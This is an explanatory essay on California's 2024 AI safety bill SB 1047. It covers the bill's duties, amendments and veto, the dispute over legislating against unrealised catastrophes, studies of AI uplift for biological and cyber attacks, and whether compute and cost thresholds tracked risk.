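# The arguments for and against California's SB 1047

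## What SB 1047 would have required and how the arguments divided

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the most expensive AI models. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a model from causing, or materially helping someone else to cause, a catastrophe such as a biological weapons attack. They would also have had to write a safety plan in advance, publish most of it, test the model before release and hire an outside auditor to check their compliance.

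State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed an early version in May, the Assembly passed a heavily amended version on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost.

### The technical and legal terms

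An AI model of the kind at issue is, in practice, a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer runs the model on data, measures the error, changes the weights slightly and repeats. Each elementary calculation in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute, a rough measure of the size of the effort. The bill's main figure for training compute was 10^26 operations. The smallest data centre that the bill counted as a "computing cluster" has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, so it would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform that many at full speed. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of full speed.

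Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. It changes the model's weights, usually for a small fraction of the original cost, and can add a skill or remove a safeguard. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines. Most people in the 2024 debate called such models "open source". A closed model's weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users only send requests to them. The difference matters for law because a developer can switch off a closed model but cannot retrieve the downloaded copies of an open one.

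Reasonable care comes from negligence law. It is the care a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances, and someone who takes it has met the standard even if harm follows. California already had a general rule of this kind. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill's March version, lists among existing laws a Civil Code section that makes people responsible for injuries caused by their failure to take ordinary care.

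### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled (final) text sent to the governor, defined a model as "covered" if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The cost excluded salaries and data, and the developer had to estimate it reasonably. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. According to the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), issued in August by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, no model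 then available reached the threshold.

The original developer would also have had duties concerning each "covered model derivative". The term included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, such as giving the model new tools. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covers only those whose fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million, so it leaves out cheaply fine-tuned copies. This looks like a drafting error. The June version had no dollar figure in that clause, and whoever added the $10 million floor in August seems to have put the same words into the definitions of both "covered model" and "covered model derivative". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text, treats any modified version of a covered model as a derivative,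 which is probably what the drafters meant.

A "critical harm" was one of four things that a covered model or a derivative had caused or materially enabled:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
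- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The legislature left "materially enabled" undefined but set some limits on it. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or from a larger software system to which the model had contributed nothing material. Amendments in August added the words "ordinary person", and Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained their purpose in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that a model that combined obscure virology papers into a usable weapon would still fall under the bill, even though every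 paper was public.

### What developers had to do

The duties followed the life of a model.

1. Before training began, the developer had to have cybersecurity suited to the model's risks, including the risk of theft by sophisticated attackers, and the ability to carry out a full shutdown. It also needed a written safety and security protocol. This had to set out the safeguards, the testing procedure, how the tests allowed for later modification of the model, and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol as written, review it every year and publish it, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and information that the law keeps confidential.
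2. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything much beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable.
3. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to such use at all.
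4. From 2026, an independent auditor had to examine compliance every year. The developer also owed the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, with the first one due within 30 days of the model's first use or release.
5. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as theft of the weights, a critical failure of controls or a model acting without a user's request, where the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.
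6. Developers could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it. The protection reached warnings about dangerous models that were not covered models, and cases in which the employer had broken no law.

Companies that rent out computing power would have had fewer duties. They would have had to identify customers who bought enough of it to train a covered model, and be able to cut those customers off. The bill also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but this provision played little part in the debate.

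The Attorney General would have enforced these requirements through civil lawsuits. Penalties for a developer could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders, though after the August amendments most civil penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat. The bill gave no one else a general right to sue over the safety duties, but it left existing claims under other laws unchanged.

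### How the text changed

The legislative tracking service LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September. The early versions worked differently. In March, the bill required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability". A hazardous capability was the ability to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model. A developer that could make the finding was exempt from most of the duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, kept the mechanism but made it optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption".

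| Subject | March and April 2024 | Enrolled text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no cost floor | Above 10^26 operations and above $100 million |
| Positive safety determination | Required before training (March); optional, as an exemption (April) | Gone; the duties apply to every covered model |
| Certification | To a state office, under penalty of perjury | Statement to the Attorney General; no new crime |
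| Frontier Model Division | New office in the Department of Technology | None; an existing agency writes the rules and a nine-member board approves them |
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against hazardous capabilities or the resulting harms (April) | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuned models | Any modified copy remained a derivative, however extensive the retraining (April) | A new covered model, with a new developer, from 3×10^25 operations and above $10 million |

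Wiener made the first large concessions at the start of June. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics had worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations, and that the "similar performance" test would in time cover small developers. Wiener dropped the test and added the $100 million floor. Transformer's *Wiener* quoted him as saying, "We're not looking to cover startups." Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that computing gets cheaper every year, so $100 million would soon buy far more than 10^26 operations and the bill's reach would shrink over time instead of growing, as it would have under the earlier version.

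Open-weight developers had two complaints of their own, the first about shutdown. The April definition covered all copies and derivatives in a person's "custody, control, or possession", and advocates of open models feared that only a closed model could comply. A June amendment addressed this, and the enrolled text refers only to models that the developer controls. The second complaint was that a developer might be held responsible for a model that somebody else had largely remade. Wiener's first answer was to release the original developer once another party's fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. Mowshowitz, who had asked for something close to this, called it a "big very welcome fix". Later in June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) set out a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations instead, and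 the $10 million floor followed in August.

The same committee removed the limited duty exemption, as part of a package that it described as clarifying and strengthening the bill. This change is hard to count as a concession to industry. Mowshowitz had defended the exemption as an easy way to avoid the bill's requirements for any developer whose model was plainly behind the dangerous frontier, and developers no longer had that option after June.

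The August amendments addressed a longer list of objections. According to Calvin's overview, they eliminated the Frontier Model Division because of worries about institutional overhead and limited civil penalties because of worries about premature enforcement. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because models can behave in unexpected ways and no developer can foresee every harm. They also stopped requiring developers to specify their exact tests before training, since testing is iterative. Finally, they removed the perjury penalty, which had applied to deliberate lies in a filing but had still hurt the bill. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, name the penalty among the reasons the bill became so controversial. The Los Angeles Times (2024)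 reported a view that the August changes weakened the bill but made the Assembly more likely to pass it.

The date of an argument matters because the bill changed. The perjury clause that critics warned about was in the bill in April but gone by September. By then, supporters could also fairly reply that the shutdown problem was gone. Not every objection about open models had been resolved, however, because the original developer still had to take reasonable care over derivatives that other people made.

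### Where the two sides disagreed

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Its best-known scientific supporters were Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also backed it. Its opponents included OpenAI and Meta; trade bodies such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress; the researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun; and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Expertise does not explain the split, since Bengio and Hinton shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with LeCun for their work on the methods behind these models.

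Kohler and Klaus judged that the two camps generally shared the aims of innovation and safety but differed over how likely and how near the various harms were. That difference explains the dispute over whether to act at all against catastrophes that had not yet happened, but it explains the other disputes less well. People who took the danger seriously could still disagree about whom to regulate and whether thresholds based on operation counts and dollar amounts would identify the right models. They could also disagree about whether "reasonable care" restated ordinary negligence law or went beyond it, and how far a developer should answer for what strangers do with its model. The two sides disputed how much the bill would burden open-weight release, startups, and companies that would have to rely on a young science of testing to comply with the law. Some opponents wanted Congress to regulate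 instead of California. After the amendments, both supporters and critics had reason to ask how much harm the remaining text would have prevented.

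## Was it right to legislate against catastrophes that had not happened?

When the legislature voted on SB 1047, no AI model had caused anything close to a critical harm, and the bill's supporters acknowledged this. In the findings that open the enrolled bill, the legislature wrote that future AI, without proper human control, "may" have the potential to help people create weapons of mass destruction. Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether that possibility justified a law.

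Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, criticized SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported regulation against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but made two objections to the bill that opponents often combined. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties or new weapons. She also called the bill "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical existential risks and said it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, praised her stand and complained in a single sentence that the bill dwelt on hypothetical risks and neglected problems such as misinformation.

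The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argued, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody can estimate the chance of such a catastrophe well enough to base a law on it.

These objections need separate answers. Someone could believe that models will soon help people build weapons and still want the legislature to deal with discrimination first. Someone else could accept that the danger is real but deny that anyone can quantify it.

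### Did the bill crowd out present harms?

Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that Congress often bundles proposals on one subject into a single package, while California's legislature takes bills one at a time and rarely expects any of them to solve a whole problem. More than 50 AI-related bills had started the session, and about 30 were still under consideration. Of the nine he listed, three dealt with deceptive election material, three with digital replicas of dead people or with sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse, and two with labelling or detecting AI-generated content. The ninth would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools.

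The list addresses most of Lofgren's complaint. It covers deepfakes and misinformation and partly covers discrimination, but it omits job losses and environmental damage, which she had also named.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, conceded in *Setting the Record Straight* that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation. He said it should not be the only AI law and asked for a "both/and" approach. His organisation was also campaigning for rules on pornographic deepfakes.

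These replies do not answer a stronger version of the objection, which is that committee time and political effort are limited, so a famous bill about bioweapons might use up what a less prominent bill about hiring software needed. That is possible, but it needs evidence from the legislature, and Lofgren named no bill in her letter that stalled because of SB 1047. Wiener also pointed out that some of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 opposed some or all of the other bills too, so it is doubtful that dropping his bill would have helped them pass.

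The remaining question is whether a state should give priority to people who are being harmed now, and laboratory results about viruses or hacking cannot settle it. Even if it should, that was a weak reason to vote against SB 1047, because the bill took no protection away from anybody.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to reason from past cases, as a car insurer does, but human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases. The second is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers estimate the odds of a catastrophic asteroid strike by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, which works because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technical progress and on government, and nobody has a dependable model of either. The third is personal judgement, but estimates vary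 widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. The median among "superforecasters", people with training and skill in forecasting, was 0.38 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why track records can't settle whose forecasts of rare events to trust. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then only slightly in score. With a floor of ε, the average gap between their scores under the logarithmic scoring rule is of the order of ε², while the random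 noise in an average over N forecasts shrinks only as √(0.1/N). Detecting the gap therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, which is a hundred million when ε is 0.01. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

The argument is a good one, but it concerns extinction, which was not SB 1047's focus. Wiener told Lofgren in his reply that the bill concerned "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)" harms, such as a new pathogen or an attack that shut down the power grid or the banks. The bill's definitions support him, since $500 million of damage was enough for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure to qualify. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, did billions of dollars of damage without the use of AI. Forecasters therefore have some past cases to start from, but these provide little evidence of how much an AI model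 would add to the danger, and the objection largely holds on that point.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, through policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Parts of SB 1047 plausibly meet that standard, such as the whistleblower protections and the cybersecurity duty. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk is harder to defend this way, and they use a restriction on open releases as their example of a burdensome policy that needs explaining to the public.

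A reader who commented beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Yet they assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this objection. In a footnote, they place the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict people's freedom, arguing that the state should not do so based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But for a supporter of the bill who thinks the public already bears a risk it did not choose, leaving developers alone is not a neutral starting point, and both sides should share the burden.

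The probability estimates still lack good data. In May 2026, Lohn wrote in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that there was little empirical evidence for assessing catastrophic AI risk. He allowed that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but argued that analysts have tools other than probabilities.

### A break-even calculation

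One way to reason without first agreeing on a probability is to turn the question round and ask how much good a law would have to do to pay for itself. Suppose that complying with SB 1047 had cost all developers together $20 million a year, and that the catastrophe in view would do $10 billion of damage. Both figures are illustrative. The law breaks even when

annual cost = reduction in annual probability × size of the harm,

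so the reduction needed is $20 million divided by $10 billion, which is 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points a year. If the law took the annual chance of such an event from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, it would just cover its cost.

The answer moves a long way when the inputs do.

| Annual cost | Size of the harm | Reduction needed in the annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $500 million | 4 percentage points |
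| $20 million | $10 billion | 0.2 percentage points |
| $20 million | $1 trillion | 0.002 percentage points |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | 10 percentage points |

The last row matters because compliance budgets leave out some of the law's costs. A developer might delay a useful model or withhold its weights, which would hurt researchers and small companies, as Lofgren feared. Opponents who expected billions in losses and supporters who expected some paperwork and testing could therefore use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions. The formula can also understate the case for the law. A mass-casualty attack may destroy little property, so the $10 billion has to include a value for lives. The formula also treats a certain loss of $20 million a year as equal to a small chance of ruin, but many people would pay extra to avoid ruin, particularly when it falls on people who had no say.

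Critics' deeper objection to such calculations is that they still depend on how likely the catastrophe is. If the annual chance of the $10 billion event is 0.1 percent, even a law that eliminated the risk would fall short of the required reduction of 0.2 percentage points. The analyst therefore has to believe that the starting risk is above 0.2 percent and that the law would remove enough of it, and nobody has measured either quantity. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn about the estimate of harm. If the harm grows to billions of lives, a 1 percent risk seems to justify almost any restriction, including a halt to AI development. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should govern how a person lives.

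Assuming a bounded harm, such as $10 billion, avoids the wager but does not supply the missing measurements. The calculation is most useful for making people state their assumptions. Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 each had to make assumptions, none of which was absurd in 2024. Supporters had to believe that the risk was at least a few tenths of a percent a year, or that the harm would be much larger than $10 billion. Opponents had to believe that the risk was smaller, that the law would barely reduce it, or that the hidden costs were large.

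### Waiting for proof

NetChoice, a technology trade association, made Lofgren's objection about evidence more bluntly. Its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" and correctly noted that nobody had yet used a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to cause a mass-casualty event. That is a strange test for legislation, because a law meant to prevent such an event would be justified only after one had happened.

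Supporters of early legislation often argue that some harms cannot be undone, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's narrower successor bill, quotes the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, on the risks of both acting early and waiting. Early measures based on thin evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while delay could leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap. The same analysis reproduces Newsom's veto message, in which he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that SB 1047 did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Lofgren likewise asked for a risk framework based on "empirical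 data" in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024).

The possibility of irreversible harm is not enough to justify a law, because one can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any new technology. Supporters also need some sign that AI is moving toward the particular disaster they want to prevent. The useful evidence is therefore about capability, meaning whether models make people better at steps toward a catastrophe or can take such steps themselves.

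### What the evidence showed in 2024

Two controlled studies of biological weapons came out in January 2024, before Wiener introduced the bill. Both measured uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI model than with the internet alone.

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had twelve teams of three play attackers planning a biological attack. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts scored the plans for viability, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two conditions. The experts judged none of the plans workable. Nobody tried to carry out a plan, and the study did not measure how far the models were from being useful. According to *RAND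 report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researchers wanted later work to use more models and more people to make the method more sensitive.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger experiment. Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and fifty students worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of making and releasing a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Experts scored the answers for accuracy out of 10 without knowing which group they came from. Biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically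 significant. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and stressed that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

Participants in the OpenAI study found step-by-step protocols and troubleshooting advice for dangerous pathogens online more easily than the researchers had expected. Because the bill had an exclusion for publicly available information, the more of this material was already online, the less a developer would have been responsible for.

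Neither result showed that the models were harmless. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences in score might have been statistically significant with many more participants. Still, Lofgren was right that the evidence available in August 2024 was slight. Wiener called it "substantial", but he relied on press reports, the opinions of individual experts, and statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and the federal standards institute NIST that such capabilities were a potential danger. Gandhi wrote that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, a stronger claim than the two controlled studies could support.

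### What has changed since

The best biological evidence now comes from a trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to teach themselves skills that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to deliver genes. Participants received a list of objectives and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols or teaching. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, and the other half had the internet without AI.

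Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis done afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

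This null result on the main question is fragile. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The models are more than a year old, the participants were novices, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as an estimate of the worst case. The result also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. Specialists and superforecasters whom the team surveyed had expected completion rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, so they were wrong about both the base rate and the effect.

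Meanwhile, developers had begun to treat the danger as a present possibility. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI set capability levels in their own safety policies and add safeguards when a model may have reached one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, also as a precaution and without definitive evidence. Claude Opus 4 was among the models that the novices in the laboratory trial could use. The trial's result is compatible with Anthropic's decision, since a company may be unable to rule out a danger that a small trial fails to detect. But together they show that a declared level establishes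 little, because the company writes the scale and applies it cautiously, and the level's reliability depends on the underlying tests.

All of this concerns the bill's first category of critical harm, mass casualties from weapons, and mostly biological weapons. The studies and the trial included no tests related to chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The evidence on cyberattacks, the second category, has changed much more. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the Anthropic model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that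 it completed an average of 22 steps. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves attacking an industrial control system.

That failure did not last long. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports results from May in which one model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Another model, GPT-5.5, completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both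 trends, though it was unclear whether this marked a new, faster trend.

"Cooling Tower" is the closer match to the bill, whose second category required an attack on critical infrastructure. The results are also slightly relevant to the third category, harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, because the models chained dozens of steps without help. But the testers had told them to attack and given them access to the network. The April ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

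None of these results is a critical harm. The experiments used a simulated network and a harmless virus, and they caused no deaths or $500 million losses. Real attacks have also come to rely more on AI, including a 2025 espionage campaign that the attackers ran largely through an AI model, but espionage is not a critical harm either.

The objection that the bill lacked evidence is therefore weaker now for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Lofgren could still defend most of her sentence on biological weapons, because the one sizeable laboratory trial found no clear effect and the strongest contrary signs are precautionary statements by developers. But "entirely theoretical" is no longer a fair description of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which government testers have watched them do from start to finish. A legislature today would have better empirical grounds for acting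 on cyberattacks before a disaster than California had in 2024.

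## Did the compute and cost thresholds track risk?

California legislators had to decide which models to regulate before anyone knew which ones were dangerous. SB 1047 covered new models only if their training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A leading venture capital firm objected that these thresholds would soon cover many startups, while Newsom objected that they left out small models that might turn out to be just as dangerous.

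### The case for counting operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using compute thresholds. With a given design and training procedure, more compute generally produces a more capable model, so a developer cannot reduce compute to avoid the law without also getting a weaker model. Benchmark scores are easier to manipulate. Developers can also estimate training compute in advance, because large runs use tens of thousands of chips and are planned in detail, so a law can require them to protect the weights before training starts. The firm that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies and universities.

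Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because three imprecise relationships connect the two. More compute lowers a model's "loss", its average error on the training task, in a fairly regular way that researchers call a scaling law. Lower loss tends to bring better capabilities, though sometimes in jumps. Greater capabilities tend to bring more risk, but risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in Transformer, relies on the narrower claim that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably show up in them first.

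Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, and to choose safeguards based on the results of that study. They compare it to the European Union's rule that online platforms with 45 million monthly users must assess their risks. Reaching that number is not treated as proof that a platform is dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on a compute threshold.

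By that standard, SB 1047 was mostly a filter. A developer that crossed the thresholds had to test its model, and the bill banned release only if an unreasonable risk remained. But a developer whose tests found nothing alarming still had to publish a protocol, undergo a yearly audit and provide a signed statement. Heim and Koessler think developers should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. The closest provision in SB 1047 was the limited duty exemption, which the Assembly committee had deleted in June.

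### What 10^26 operations cost

How much the $100 million test added to the operation count depends on the price of computing and on how efficiently the developer uses it. Suppose each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40 percent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024. Then

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

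At $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $139 million, so any model above that compute threshold would also pass the $100 million test. If the price falls below about $1.44 an hour, the same run costs less than $100 million, and a model could pass the compute test but not the dollar test.

Published estimates are lower than $139 million. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million, assuming a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. Their figure implies about 7×10^14 useful operations a second, which is also optimistic. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put the cost at around $100 million, the bill's floor.

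| Useful operations per chip per second | Cost of 10^26 operations at $3 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10^14 | $208 million | $139 million | $69 million |
| 7×10^14 | $119 million | $79 million | $40 million |

As the table shows, two companies could train equally capable models with the same number of operations, yet the bill could regulate only the less efficient one, because its training took more chip-hours and so cost more. The bill let developers calculate this cost themselves as long as the calculation was reasonable, so a company near the threshold would have had some discretion over whether its model was covered.

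The bill's reach would also have shrunk over time, as Mowshowitz had complained when Wiener added the floor. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If cloud prices followed that trend, a run that cost $139 million when the bill passed would cost $100 million about a year later. From then on, the operation count would hardly matter. By the end of 2028, a model would have to exceed about 3×10^26 operations to be covered, because $100 million would buy that many. The bill's inflation adjustment would raise that figure slightly.

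### Would the thresholds have swept in startups?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024), however, told Wiener in a letter of 2 August that it was "a virtual certainty" that the bill's thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups. The firm compared them to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted the sale of supercomputers above a speed that a modern smartphone would exceed.

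That comparison works for a threshold set only in operations, which is what the bill had until June, but not for one that also sets a minimum cost. Cheaper computing makes it easier for a small company to reach 10^26 operations, but not to spend $100 million.

The firm also argued that even early-stage startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, and noted that several had raised more than that from investors. But a funding round also pays for staff, data and perhaps several models, while the bill counted only the computing cost of training a single model. Some startups do spend that much on one training run, but they are large companies by any ordinary measure, and it is hard to see why a law about catastrophic risk should exempt them for being young.

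Andreessen Horowitz had better grounds for its complaint about fine-tuning, since the version of the bill it criticized set no minimum cost for a fine-tuned model. The August amendments added a minimum of $10 million. Few startups would have been affected even without it, because on the assumptions above, fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations would cost about $42 million at $2 an hour. The minimum would exempt a model fine-tuned with that much compute only if the price fell below 48 cents an hour.

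The letter also said that three existing models were above 3×10^25 operations and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year. This was a mistake, because that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The threshold for new models was 10^26, and Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that no known model had crossed it by the end of 2024.

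The firm was right that the number would grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. The forecast counts models regardless of cost, and SB 1047 would have covered fewer of them because it also set a minimum training cost. One company can also produce many of the models. Startups that build on other companies' models might still have borne some of the bill's cost indirectly, but few would have become developers of covered models themselves.

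### Newsom's objection

Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the key question was whether to base the threshold on the cost and number of computations or to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of these factors. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also thought the law might curtail useful innovation.

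He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions", he wrote, so long as a large system performed them. He wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology and was based on an empirical analysis of where it was heading.

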